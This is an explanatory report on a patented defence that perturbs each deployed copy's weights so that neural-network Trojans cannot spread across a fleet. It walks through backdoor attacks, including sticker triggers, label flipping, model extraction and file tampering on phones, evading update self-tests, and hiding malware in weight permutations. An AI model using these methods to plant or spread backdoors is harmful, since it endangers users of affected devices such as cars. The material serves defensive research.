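# Making copies of a neural network differ to stop Trojans from spreading between them

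## What is a Trojan in a neural network, and why do identical copies share the risk?

A Trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has put into a neural network. The network misbehaves only where the attacker wants it to and otherwise performs almost as well as before. Manufacturers often train one network and install it on every unit of a product. Thousands or even millions of devices may then hold the same file, and a Trojan that works on one of them will work on all of them.

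Brooks Olney and Robert Karam of the University of South Florida proposed giving each device a slightly different version of the model. Every weight would be shifted by a small random amount, so that a malicious change built for one version would fail on the others or visibly damage them. They published the idea in a journal paper, *Diverse, Neural Trojan Resilient Ecosystem of Neural Network IP* (Olney and Karam, 2022), and hold a patent on it, *Deploying neural-trojan-resistant convolutional neural networks* (Karam and Olney, 2023), which they applied for in March 2021. This report calls the trained network from which all versions derive the original model, the version on one device a copy, and all the copies in use the fleet, which Olney and Karam call an "ecosystem".

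### Weights, training and retraining

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers in it, and most of those numbers are weights. Each neuron, the smallest unit of the network, takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. With inputs of 1 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, for instance, the sum before the bias is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early demonstration of Trojans in image classifiers, write the calculation for a whole layer *i* as

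a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a_{i−1} is the output of the preceding layer, w_i the layer's weights, b_i its biases and φ the non-linear function. The last layer gives one score per class ("stop sign", "speed limit"), and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Their small network for handwritten digits has about 280,000 weights, by the layer sizes they list.

Training sets a network's weights using examples with known answers. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the total loss. The developers then check accuracy on a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training. Retraining resumes this process from existing weights, with new data or for a related task. Gu and colleagues estimate that retraining takes a few hours on one processor, compared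 with weeks on many processors for training from scratch.

Whoever controls the training labels influences what the weights encode. Because a trained model is a file of numbers, anyone who can write to that file can change what the device does without altering its program.

### The stop sign with a sticker

Gu and colleagues worked with a detector for US road signs that distinguishes stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They took pictures of stop signs, pasted an image about the size of a sticky note onto each sign, labeled the pictures "speed limit" and added them to the detector's training data. They repeated the experiment with three different stickers.

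| Sticker | Average accuracy on ordinary signs | Stickered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The sticker is the trigger, the input pattern that activates the Trojan. The right-hand column gives the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. When the researchers stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

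A buyer who tests such a network on ordinary signs would see little evidence of the Trojan. The network with the flower Trojan had slightly higher average accuracy than the network without a Trojan. The bomb Trojan lowered the average by 2.9 percentage points, which a buyer might question if they had an exact figure to compare. The Trojan was harder to detect in a network that read handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner of the image, and Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's chosen label to at most 0.09% of digits with the trigger.

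Yellow square stickers lowered the average accuracy of a network without a Trojan from 90.0% to 82.0%. The accuracy of a network with a Trojan that sends every stickered sign to a random wrong class fell to 1.3%. The researchers also found groups of neurons in the sign detector's last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture, so one set of weights contained both the normal classifier and a detector for the sticker.

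### Label flipping and adversarial examples

A label-flipping attack needs no trigger. The attacker changes some labels in the training data, say from 1 to 7, and retrains the model, which then mistakes more 1s for 7s. These mistakes occur on ordinary images, so a validation set with enough 1s can reveal the attack unless the attacker keeps the extra errors rare. Gu and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and others in which corrupting 10% of the training data made a model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. They expect a routine validation test to expose an effect of that size. A Trojan with a trigger can reach a similar success rate and still pass the test, because no validation image carries the trigger.

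In their patent, Karam and Olney count label flipping as a Trojan attack. They used it in all their experiments because they considered it easy to carry out and applicable to any network architecture, so their results are for a more visible kind of Trojan attack.

An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a model whose weights nobody has tampered with. Gu and colleagues liken such inputs to bugs in the network. A sticker on a stop sign can be an adversarial example or the trigger for a Trojan. An attacker who has planted a Trojan can choose any pattern as the trigger, including one that a passer-by would ignore, but without a Trojan the attacker has to search for a pattern that happens to cause the error.

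An attack transfers when an attacker builds it on one copy of a network and it also works on another. Researchers mostly use the term for adversarial examples that fool several models of different design. Karam and Olney apply it to malicious updates that an attacker moves from one device to the next. Both kinds of attack transfer between identical copies without any effort, because the same weights give the same answer to the same input.

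### When a Trojan can enter

An attacker's earliest opportunity to insert a Trojan comes before the copies exist. A company may pay an outside firm to train its network, or download a trained network from a public collection and adapt it. Gu and colleagues studied both situations, in which the attacker supplies a model that meets the company's accuracy target but contains a Trojan. The Trojan then passes into the copies the company makes. Small random shifts of the weights are not meant to remove it.

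An attacker can also alter one copy after installation. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) overwrote weights in the computer's memory while the model was running. They produced the behaviour they wanted with a few small patches and only limited access to training data.

A third way to insert a Trojan is through an update. Manufacturers send new weights to devices in the field to improve or repair a model, and an attacker who can pass off a file as one of these updates can reach many copies at once.

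Olney and Karam's defence is aimed at malicious updates and tampering with installed copies. It is meant to stop an attacker from reusing the same change on other copies, but it does not protect the copy the attacker already holds.

### Olney and Karam's attacker

In the patent's example, the owner of a self-driving car has learned to get past its security and wants to corrupt other cars of the same model.

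1. The attacker gains access to one device, which Karam and Olney call the "oracle", and can feed it inputs and observe its answers.
2. From this device the attacker extracts a copy of the classification model.
3. The attacker mislabels part of a set of training data, retrains the extracted model on it and turns the result into an update file.
4. The attacker installs the update on the oracle and checks that it causes the intended misclassification and that the device accepts it.
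5. The attacker sends the same file to other devices that are reachable over a network.

In the fourth step, the attacker must get past a self-test that Karam and Olney assume every device runs. The test measures the model's accuracy on stored test inputs before and after an update. The device may also compare the distribution of the weights and verify a checksum of the update file. The attacker avoids detection by making the misclassification too rare for the self-test to catch.

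This attacker does not need to know the network's architecture in advance, but does need some of the original training data, or similar data, and a way around any other protections on the update channel. For a Trojan with a trigger, the attacker must also influence what the victim's device sees, for example by putting stickers on signs. The attacker does not have the weights stored on the other devices, but does not need them if the whole fleet runs identical copies of the network. An update that passes the self-test on the attacker's own car will then pass it on every other car, so the attacker can perfect the update without risking a failed attempt on someone else's vehicle.

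The patent describes extracting the model by trial and error with inputs and outputs, which fits poorly with its other assumptions. A model rebuilt this way imitates the original's behaviour but does not generally have the same weights, and an update that alters stored weights must be based on their correct values. An attacker would do better to copy the model file itself.

### Tampering with models on phones

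Researchers have shown that this is often possible on phones. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on models inside mobile apps, describes a road-sign case much like the one above. An attacker takes the model out of a sign-recognition app, plants a Trojan in it, puts it back and activates the Trojan with triggers on particular signs. Apps store their models in recognisable file formats, and an encrypted model must be decrypted in memory before the phone can run it. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on recovering models from compiled programs, cites an earlier study by Sun and others, which found that 41% of apps with machine-learning models did not protect them and that 66% of the protected ones still allowed extraction.

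An attacker can change the extracted model without training it. In the DeepPayload attack, Li and others take a finished model apart into its graph of operations, add a branch that looks for the trigger, and reassemble it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), another review, notes that this works on models that are already compiled and deployed, without access to the training data. Unlike DeepPayload, the more recent TYPHON attack keeps the model's structure and rewrites selected weights, which is closer to what Olney and Karam have in mind. According to Huang and colleagues, TYPHON can produce backdoor effects while the model still performs well on normal inputs. For *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025), researchers extracted 89 models from a collection of 38,387 real apps and used them to develop attacks with triggers that a human cannot see.

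Huang and colleagues regard tampering with the model file as more practical than controlling the input to a victim's phone, because the file sits on hardware that the attacker can own. They also warn that many published attacks rely on strong assumptions. The attacker has to find the few weights that matter among a great many, and a change to the file may be noticeable. Altering the model on one's own phone also doesn't alter it on anyone else's. The evidence for the early steps of Olney and Karam's scenario is therefore much better than the evidence for the last step, the spread through a fleet, which their defence is meant to block.

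### From diverse software to diverse chips

The idea of protecting machines by making them differ comes from software, where a flaw in a mass-market program gives attackers the same way into every copy (Coffman and Gearhart, 2019). Deliberate variety was first used to make software more reliable, and *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) traces it to experiments in the mid-1970s. In N-version programming, an early method, several teams independently write the same program, the versions run side by side, and a vote among their results outweighs any one team's errors.

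The use of diversity against attackers followed in the late 1990s. In *Building diverse computer systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) observed that diversity makes biological populations robust and that computers have very little of it. They proposed randomising programs without changing their specified behaviour, so that users would notice no difference but an attack that depended on the details of one installation would fail on another. Producing a separate version for every customer was a practical obstacle for a long time, but Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) considered it solved because vendors could make the versions with cloud computing and deliver them over the internet.

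Karam had applied the principle to hardware before he turned to neural networks. A field-programmable gate array is a chip whose circuits the user configures by loading a file, the bitstream. Chips of one type are identical and accept the same bitstream, a situation Karam summed up in his conference slides as "break one, break all". Karam, Hoque and colleagues (2017), in *MUTARCH*, designed chips that each differ according to a key, which is partly fixed in the hardware and partly changes over time. The manufacturer scrambles each bitstream with the key of its intended chip, and only that chip's circuitry reverses the scrambling. In the team's tests, scrambled and original files differed in about 8 of the 16 bits in each lookup table, as one would expect of two unrelated files. The protection added up to 14% in delay and 13% in chip area, and it required a new generation of chips.

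Olney, whose doctoral dissertation under Karam was on the security of machine learning on such chips, worked with him to apply the scheme to trained models, so that each device has its own version and each update fits only one device. A MUTARCH chip undoes the scrambling exactly, so the circuit does the same work on every device, but a network with shifted weights runs on the altered numbers and computes a slightly different function from the original. Only testing can establish whether it still classifies as well.

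## How are many different copies made from one trained model?

Karam and Olney start from a trained network and make copies with the same layers and connections but different weights. Their procedure, stochastic parameter mutation, has one setting, the mutation threshold t, which is the largest fraction by which a weight may change.

### Shifting every weight at random

To make one copy, the manufacturer's program does the following for each weight w in the original model:

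1. Draw a random number u, uniformly between 0 and t.
2. Store w(1 + u) in the copy.

Bias terms keep their original values. To make the next copy, the program repeats the process on the original model with new random numbers. The table shows two copies of four weights, made with t = 0.05.

| Original weight | u for copy A | Copy A | u for copy B | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.5155 | 0.004 | 0.5020 |
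| −0.2 | 0.008 | −0.2016 | 0.042 | −0.2084 |
| 0.08 | 0.045 | 0.0836 | 0.015 | 0.0812 |
| −0.01 | 0.020 | −0.0102 | 0.037 | −0.01037 |

Suppose the four weights belong to one neuron with a bias of 0, and all four inputs are 1. The neuron's sum is 0.37 in the original model, 0.3873 in copy A and 0.3644 in copy B. Any draw gives a sum between 0.3595 and 0.399, because the positive weights can add at most 5% of 0.58 and the negative ones can subtract at most 5% of 0.21.

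Since u is never negative, every weight moves away from zero. In their patent, Karam and Olney report that shifts in both directions affect accuracy more. They attribute this to positive and negative weights moving towards each other, which displaces the neuron's decision boundary further. Another reason is that a range from −t to t is twice as wide as one from 0 to t, so it scatters the weights twice as much. With one-way shifts at t = 0.05, weights grow by 2.5% on average, which mostly scales up the neuron's sum. The scatter around that average distorts the sum, but its standard deviation is only 1.4%. Karam and Olney leave the biases unchanged because doing so helped accuracy and hardly changed the results of their attack trials.

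The patent describes the copies as "structurally different but functionally equivalent", which isn't quite accurate because the network's structure stays the same and its function changes a little.

The manufacturer keeps the weights of every copy in a secure database because each later update has to match the copy it is meant for. Karam and Olney put the size of AlexNet, an image classifier with about 62 million parameters, at 237 megabytes, so a million copies would need about 237 terabytes. They suggest compressing the stored models. A manufacturer could also store only the original model and the starting value (the seed) of the random number generator for each copy, and recompute the weights when needed.

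### Why a small shift changes many bits

Computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. The number 0.1, for example, is about 1.6 × 2^−4. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits holds the exponent (here −4), and the rest hold the significand (here 1.6). The format omits the leading 1 of the significand because it is the same for every ordinary number. A 32-bit number has 8 bits for the exponent and 23 for the significand, and a 16-bit "half-precision" number has 5 and 10.

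If the weight 0.1 grows by 1%, it becomes 0.101, or 1.616 × 2^−4. The sign and the exponent stay the same.

| Format | Value | Sign | Exponent | Significand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.1 | 0 | 01111011 | 100 1100 1100 1100 1100 1101 |
| 32-bit | 0.101 | 0 | 01111011 | 100 1110 1101 1001 0001 0111 |
| 16-bit | 0.1 | 0 | 01011 | 10 0110 0110 |
| 16-bit | 0.101 | 0 | 01011 | 10 0111 0111 |

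In the 32-bit format, 9 of the 23 significand bits differ. In the 16-bit format, 2 of the 10 do.

The same thing happens with decimal digits. Adding 1% to 3,141,593 gives 3,173,009, which keeps the first two digits and changes the other five. The last bit of the 32-bit number in the table represents less than one hundred-millionth. A shift of 0.001 is more than 130,000 times that amount, so the bit is almost equally likely to end up as 0 or 1.

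Karam and Olney compare this to the avalanche effect in cryptography, where a small change to a cipher's input changes much of its output. The comparison fits only the low-order bits, because the leading bits, which determine nearly all of the number's value, mostly stay the same.

### Hamming distance

The Hamming distance between two stored models is the share of bits in which they differ. It is about 50% for unrelated files, as it was for MUTARCH's scrambled bitstreams. Karam and Olney took 50% as their ideal because they thought it would leave an attacker most uncertain about another copy. They measured the distance on a small handwritten-digit classifier in 32-bit and 16-bit form, raising t from 1% to 10% in steps of 0.2 percentage points and generating 1,000 copies at each step.

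In the 32-bit network, the distance was over 40% at t = 1%. It grew roughly with the logarithm of t and approached 50%. These figures cover only the significand, the part the method can scramble. The sign never flipped, because multiplying by a positive number cannot change it. In the exponent, only the three lowest bits flipped, each with a probability below 5%. An exponent changes only when a weight crosses a power of two, as when 0.498 grows to 0.503.

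A rough calculation gives the same result. At t = 1%, the largest shifts in a 32-bit number are around 2^17 times the value of its last bit. The lowest 17 bits flip about half of the time, and the higher ones less and less often, so on average 9 or 10 of the 23 significand bits flip, or about 41%. Doubling t randomizes one more bit and adds about two percentage points, which explains the slow growth. By the same calculation, the distance in a 16-bit network is lower, about 30% at t = 1% and 40% at t = 5%, because the shorter significand has fewer low-order bits. Including the sign and exponent lowers the 41% for 32-bit numbers to about 30%.

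### Different bits, similar function

Two networks can have a large Hamming distance and still behave similarly, because Hamming distance counts all bits equally, whereas a network's output depends on the values that the bits represent. Flipping only the highest exponent bit of 0.1 in the 32-bit format changes it to about 3.4 × 10^37, and a network with that weight would probably be useless.

The patent mentions an attack that made a network assign 92% of test images to a class of the attackers' choice by flipping 84 bits out of 88 million, or about one in a million. Karam and Olney's copies differ from the original in over 40% of their significand bits and still recognise digits almost as well.

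The distance is also a poor measure of what an attacker can know about another copy. Someone who reads the file as a list of numbers knows every weight of the original model to within a few per cent, however many low-order bits have flipped. The flipped bits matter much less for an update that adds a number to each weight than for one that acts on bits directly, such as Olney and Karam's XOR updates.

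### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

Copies can also differ without any change in function. Hidden units are the neurons between a network's input and output, and their order within a layer is arbitrary. If two units in a layer swap positions and keep all their connections, the next layer still adds up the same contributions.

The small network below has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each unit applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative sums with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

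| Version | First unit: incoming weights; bias; outgoing weight | Second unit: incoming weights; bias; outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, −0.2; 0.1; 2 | −0.3, 0.4; 0; 3 |
| Reordered | −0.3, 0.4; 0; 3 | 0.5, −0.2; 0.1; 2 |
| Rescaled | 2, −0.8; 0.4; 0.5 | −0.3, 0.4; 0; 3 |

For inputs of 1 and 2, the original units produce 0.2 and 0.5, and the output is 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.9. The reordered network computes 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2, which is the same. In the rescaled network, the first unit's incoming weights and bias are four times as large and its outgoing weight is a quarter as large. The unit now produces 0.8 and contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, as before. Both networks also match the original's output for any other input.

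Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, set out the general argument for reordering. Let W_1 be the matrix of incoming weights, with one row per hidden unit, and W_2 the matrix of outgoing weights. A permutation matrix P, which contains a single 1 in each row and column and 0 everywhere else, puts the units in a new order. The reordered network has the weights

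W_1′ = P W_1 and W_2′ = W_2 Pᵀ

where Pᵀ, the transpose of P, restores the old order. Because ReLU acts on each unit separately, it makes no difference whether the reordering happens before or after it. The output is therefore

W_2 Pᵀ ReLU(P W_1 x) = W_2 Pᵀ P ReLU(W_1 x) = W_2 ReLU(W_1 x)

which is the output of the original network. Any biases in the first layer move along with their units. The argument holds for every activation function that treats the units one by one.

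Rescaling requires more of the activation function σ. According to *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), it works if σ(αz) = ασ(z) for every positive α. ReLU meets this condition, but smooth functions such as the sigmoid do not. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026), a study of programs that infer what a network depicts from its weights, combines both operations and uses powers of two from 1/16 to 16 as scale factors. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, so it causes no rounding unless the result leaves the format's range. Stochastic parameter mutation instead scrambles the significand and mostly leaves the exponent alone.

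Reordering makes the copies' stored weights differ in value as well as in bits. In the table, the first stored weight is 0.5 in the original and −0.3 in the reordered copy. Stochastic parameter mutation with t = 0.05 would always keep the first weight between 0.5 and 0.525.

### How many copies reordering allows

A layer of n units can be ordered in n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 2 × 1 ways, which is 2 for two units, 3,628,800 for ten and about 2.4 × 10^18 for twenty. Each hidden layer can be ordered independently, so the total for the network is the product of the numbers for its hidden layers.

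Wood and Stringer calculated how much data an attacker could hide in the order of the units in several large language models. For Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers with 14,336 reorderable units each, they found 5,715,794 bits, which corresponds to at least 2^5,715,794 different versions that compute the same function.

Some weights are harder to move than others. Many networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The input and output have to be in the same order to be added correctly, so the layer can't be reordered on its own. In *NeuPerm*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2025) reordered units only where no such connection interfered. They moved all the weights of the image classifier VGG11, 80% of those of ResNet50 and about 60% of those of the language model Llama-3.2-1B. Wood and Stringer moved all the weights in language models by also reordering the vector that passes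 through the layers, using the same order at every layer, and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it.

Some parts of a network can be reordered in only a few ways. Each attention layer of TinyLlama, a small language model, has four groups of weights that can trade places, which allows only 24 orders. Any given group stays in its original place in 6 of them. Wood and Stringer avoid this by using only derangements, which are orders that move every group. This would not be enough for a fleet, because the copies also need to differ from one another. With four groups, at most four copies can differ from one another in every position.

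### Is the function really the same?

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Wood and Stringer measured the effect by comparing original and reordered versions of TinyLlama on 500 sentences. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 7 stored significand bits, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) at 98.8% of positions. In 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, the agreement was 100% to two decimal places, which suggests that rounding caused the disagreements.

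For GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model, the agreement in 16-bit arithmetic was 97.1%. Storing TinyLlama's weights in about 8 bits each, one of the mildest common ways to compress a model, changed its output more than reordering did. Gilkarov and Dubin found that three of four image classifiers had exactly the same accuracy after reordering, and the fourth lost 0.002 percentage points.

### Reordering as a protection

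Researchers have recently used these operations to protect models, though not to stop Trojans from spreading through a fleet. One use is against malware that an attacker has hidden in a model's weights, for example in their low-order bits. A small script reassembles the malware when a user loads the model, but it has to find each piece in its expected place. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry*, proposed to break such schemes by reordering the network.

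Gilkarov and Dubin tested reordering on MaleficNet, a method that spreads the hidden program over many weights and adds error correction so that it survives moderate noise. Full reordering left the hidden signal far too weak to recover in every model they list, but reordering up to 40% of the weights was not enough. In Wood and Stringer's tests on TinyLlama, their more complete version of reordering destroyed the program in every trial. Gilkarov and Dubin's version never did so when the program was in the embeddings, the weights that represent the model's vocabulary. Wood and Stringer also showed that an attacker can use reordering to hide data. They stored a 703,718-byte image in the order of Mistral 7B's units and recovered it without error.

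Reordering disrupts this kind of malware because the script depends on where the weights are. A Trojan in the original model depends only on what the network computes, so it survives reordering. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) uses reordering as only one component of a defence that removes Trojans.

The closest parallel to Olney and Karam's aim is a defence against model merging. Anyone can average the weights of two models derived from the same pretrained model to get the skills of both without paying for training. Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Disrupting Model Merging*, try to prevent this with a method called PaRaMS. It reorders a model's units to move its weights as far as possible from those of the pretrained model. In the attention layers, it also multiplies some matrices by random scale factors and divides the matching ones by the same factors. They report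 that the protected model works as before but gives poor results when merged with another. Averaging two weights is useful only if they belong to corresponding units. A malicious update that adds numbers to the weights of a second copy depends on the same correspondence.

An attacker who has the weights of both networks may be able to restore the correspondence between them. *Model Unmerging* (2025) criticises the scale factors in PaRaMS as relatively easy to reverse-engineer, because an attacker can estimate them one dimension at a time. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) describes later schemes that use more general secret matrices in the attention layers. To undo reordering, the attacker has to match the units of one network to those of the other. Wei and colleagues adapted their own optimisation from a method that does this, but looked for the order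 that maximises the distance between two models instead of minimising it. *Find the Lady* (2023) presents a way to put shuffled neurons back in order and also considers networks whose weights have changed since the shuffle, for instance through further training. Adding small random shifts to a reordered copy may therefore do little to prevent matching.

Olney and Karam assume the attacker has the weights of only one device, which is not enough for this kind of matching. An attacker with two devices could work out how their orders relate, but would learn nothing from this about the order on a third if the manufacturer chose each order independently.

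## How much accuracy does the difference between copies cost?

Unlike reordering, stochastic parameter mutation changes what each copy computes, so a manufacturer needs to know how many extra mistakes the copies make.

### The sweep on the digit classifier

In their patent, *Deploying neural-trojan-resistant convolutional neural networks*, Karam and Olney compared the accuracy of their copies with that of the original model. They trained the original, a version of the small convolutional network LeNet-5, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network has two convolutional layers, each followed by a pooling layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. After these come two fully connected layers and a softmax layer, which turns its scores for the ten digits into probabilities. The original classified about 99% of the test images correctly.

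Karam and Olney tested the accuracy of the 1,000 copies they had made at each value of t to measure the Hamming distance. Accuracy fell gradually as t rose, but the loss was still below 0.02% at t = 10%. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, that is fewer than two additional mistakes. Up to t = 5%, accuracy stayed at or above that of the original. Karam and Olney did not want to accept any loss, so they made 5%, the largest value that appeared to cause none, the maximum in their attack trials.

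The exact position of this limit means little. For a classifier with 99% accuracy, the random choice of 10,000 test images creates an uncertainty of about 0.1 percentage points, five times the largest reported loss. Testing the copies and the original on the same images reduces this uncertainty, but the difference still depends on a few badly written digits, and another test set might put the limit at 3% or 8%. It is much safer to conclude that accuracy hardly changes anywhere in the range.

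A manufacturer also has to consider how far individual copies stray from the average accuracy. Suppose a mutation changes the answer on 20 of the 10,000 images, and the original model got half of those 20 right. Some answers become wrong and others become right, so the average loss is close to zero, but a typical copy could end up four or five images better or worse than the original. That difference of 0.04 or 0.05 percentage points is more than twice the average loss at t = 10%. Karam and Olney plotted the accuracy of every copy at each value of t and regarded anything under 99% as undesirable. To meet that standard on every device, a manufacturer would have to test each copy and replace any below 99%, which takes little computation for a small classifier.

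Digits are an easy case because there are only ten classes, and most images resemble one of them far more than the others. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that models tolerated more random noise in their weights on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, than on GPQA, a harder set of science questions. A sign detector like the one in Gu and colleagues' experiments, which was 90% accurate on ordinary signs, probably has many more borderline images than a digit classifier.

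### Why random shifts do so little harm

The following calculation is not in the patent. The random number u in a copy's weight has a mean of t/2 and a variance of t²/12. With e = u − t/2 for the deviation from the mean, the weight splits into two parts:

w(1 + u) = w(1 + t/2) + we

The first part multiplies every weight in the network by the same number, 1 + t/2. In a ReLU network without biases, this cannot change the answer. ReLU and pooling both pass a positive factor through unchanged, so in a network with L layers of weights, all the final scores are multiplied by (1 + t/2)^L. With five layers and t = 0.05, this factor is 1.025^5, or about 1.13. The highest of the ten scores therefore stays the highest, and the network's confidence rises slightly.

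Karam and Olney leave their network's biases unchanged. To stay in proportion to the weighted inputs, the biases would have to grow by 2.5% in the first layer and 13% in the fifth. The common factor is therefore not entirely harmless in practice, though biases usually contribute much less to a neuron's sum than the weighted inputs do.

The second part differs from weight to weight. At t = 0.05, e has a standard deviation of t/√12, or 1.44%. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs of 1, with 60 weights of 0.1 and 40 of −0.1, so its original sum is 2. Each contribution then has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.00144. The errors are independent and partly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.00144 = 0.0144, compared with 0.144 if they all pointed the same way. This is 0.7% of the neuron's sum.

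The errors change the answer only if they close the gap between the two highest scores. Suppose this neuron gives the score of the correct class, and a second neuron with the same scatter gives the score of the runner-up. If the original scores are 2 and 1.5, the gap is about 25 standard deviations wide, and no copy would reverse the order. If the runner-up's score is 1.98, roughly one copy in six would. Errors from earlier layers add to the scatter, but mutation still changes the answer only for images on which the original model's top two scores were nearly equal.

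The errors cancel less when a sum has few weights. If a single input dominates a neuron's sum, the sum varies by the full 1.44%. A convolutional filter of 5 × 5 weights has only 25 errors to average, and it applies the same 25 errors at every position in the image. If the 25 contributions are equal and have the same sign, the filter's output still varies by only 0.3%.

### Shifts in one direction or in both

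Karam and Olney attribute the greater loss of accuracy from two-way shifts to polarity, meaning that positive and negative weights move towards each other. The table shows a test of this explanation on the neuron with 60 positive and 40 negative weights.

| Range of shifts | Mean of the sum | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5% | 2.05 | 0.0144 | 1.80 to 2.30 |
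| −5% to 5% | 2.00 | 0.0289 | 1.50 to 2.50 |
| −2.5% to 2.5% | 2.00 | 0.0144 | 1.75 to 2.25 |

Shifts between −t and t have four times the variance of shifts between 0 and t (t²/3 instead of t²/12), which alone doubles the random error in the sum. The signs of the weights don't affect this error, because the variance of the sum depends on the square of each contribution, so a neuron with 100 positive weights of 0.1 would have the same standard deviations as the one in the table.

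Polarity matters in the extreme case. The sum is highest when every positive weight grows and every negative weight shrinks towards zero as much as possible. Shifts away from zero rule out the shrinking. But with 100 independent draws, a sum anywhere near the extremes practically never occurs.

Karam and Olney compared two ranges that differ in both width and direction, so their result cannot show whether polarity or width caused the difference in accuracy. Testing shifts between −t/2 and t/2 would help separate the two explanations, because these shifts have the same variance as shifts between 0 and t but let positive and negative weights move towards each other. If polarity were the cause, these copies should be less accurate than the one-way copies. If width were the cause, they should be about as accurate, or slightly more accurate because the biases would stay in proportion to the weights.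 The calculation also predicts that two-way shifts at t = 5% reduce accuracy about as much as one-way shifts at 10%, which reduced it by less than 0.02% on the digit classifier.

### Weights stored in 8 bits

Many devices store weights in 8 bits to save memory and time. In a common scheme, each weight is a whole number from −127 to 127, multiplied by a step size that a group of weights shares. Karam and Olney tested 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which neighbouring values differ by at most 0.1%. Shifting a weight by a few per cent almost always changes its stored value in those formats, but in 8-bit whole numbers the shift is often lost to rounding.

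Suppose the manufacturer mutates the stored whole numbers with t = 0.05 and rounds each result to the nearest whole number. A weight of 8 can grow to at most 8.4, so it always rounds back to 8.

| Stored weight | Largest value before rounding | Copies in which it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.4 | 100% |
| 20 | 21 | 50% |
| 50 | 52.5 | 20% |
| 100 | 105 | 10% |

A weight of size q never changes if q is at most 0.5/t, which is 10 in this case. Above that limit, it stays the same with probability 0.5/(qt). Weights above about 121 may also reach the maximum of 127.

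Karam and Olney note that a network's weights typically follow a normal distribution around zero, so small weights are common. If the largest weight is four standard deviations from zero, about 56% of a copy's weights would be identical to the original's. With 4-bit whole numbers from −7 to 7, no weight would change, because even 7 could grow only to 7.35, which rounds back to 7. The mutation would not reduce accuracy, but only because every copy would be identical.

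The manufacturer could instead mutate the precise weights before rounding them. A small weight near a rounding boundary can then round to the next whole number. A weight around 8 would change this way in about one copy in five, which is an improvement, but most small weights would still match.

Another method for 8-bit models would be to move randomly chosen weights up or down by one step. Rounding a model to 8 bits already introduces errors of up to half a step, with a variance of 1/12 of the squared step. Moving one weight in twelve would add the same variance again. Such rounding errors seem to do little damage. Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, tested 12 language models on programming tasks and found that 8-bit storage lowered their performance by 0.36% on average and 4-bit storage by 1.19%. Moving one weight in twelve might lower performance by about as much as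 the 8-bit rounding did, but eleven weights in twelve would be the same in each copy as in the original.

### How much noise large models tolerate

Karam and Olney suggest that shifting the weights in certain layers may be enough for larger networks, but their accuracy figures come from the digit classifier. The best evidence on large models comes from research on other problems.

One of these problems is the design of chips that compute inside their memory. Such a chip stores each weight as a physical quantity in a memory cell and cannot set it exactly, so each chip runs its own slightly wrong version of the model. The result resembles Olney and Karam's fleet, except that the differences are accidental. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) model these errors in *Beyond Autoregression* by replacing each weight w with w(1 + σZ), where Z is drawn from the standard normal distribution and σ sets the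 noise strength. As in a mutated copy, the error is proportional to the weight and stays the same from one input to the next.

The language model Llama-3-8B solved 51.2% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K on a cluster of 16 chips with errors equivalent to σ = 0.15, compared with 74.8% on ordinary hardware. Feng and colleagues provisionally set σ = 0.03 as the limit for losing no more than 2% of the original score.

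Their σ is the standard deviation of the relative error, which for one-way mutation is about t/√12. A σ of 0.03 corresponds to a t of about 10%, and t = 5% corresponds to a σ of about 0.014, half the limit. The accuracy lost to small random errors is usually proportional to their variance, so at t = 5% the relative loss might be around 0.5%, or four or five of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. That loss would be modest, but the 2% relative loss at t = 10% is about a hundred times what Karam and Olney measured on digits.

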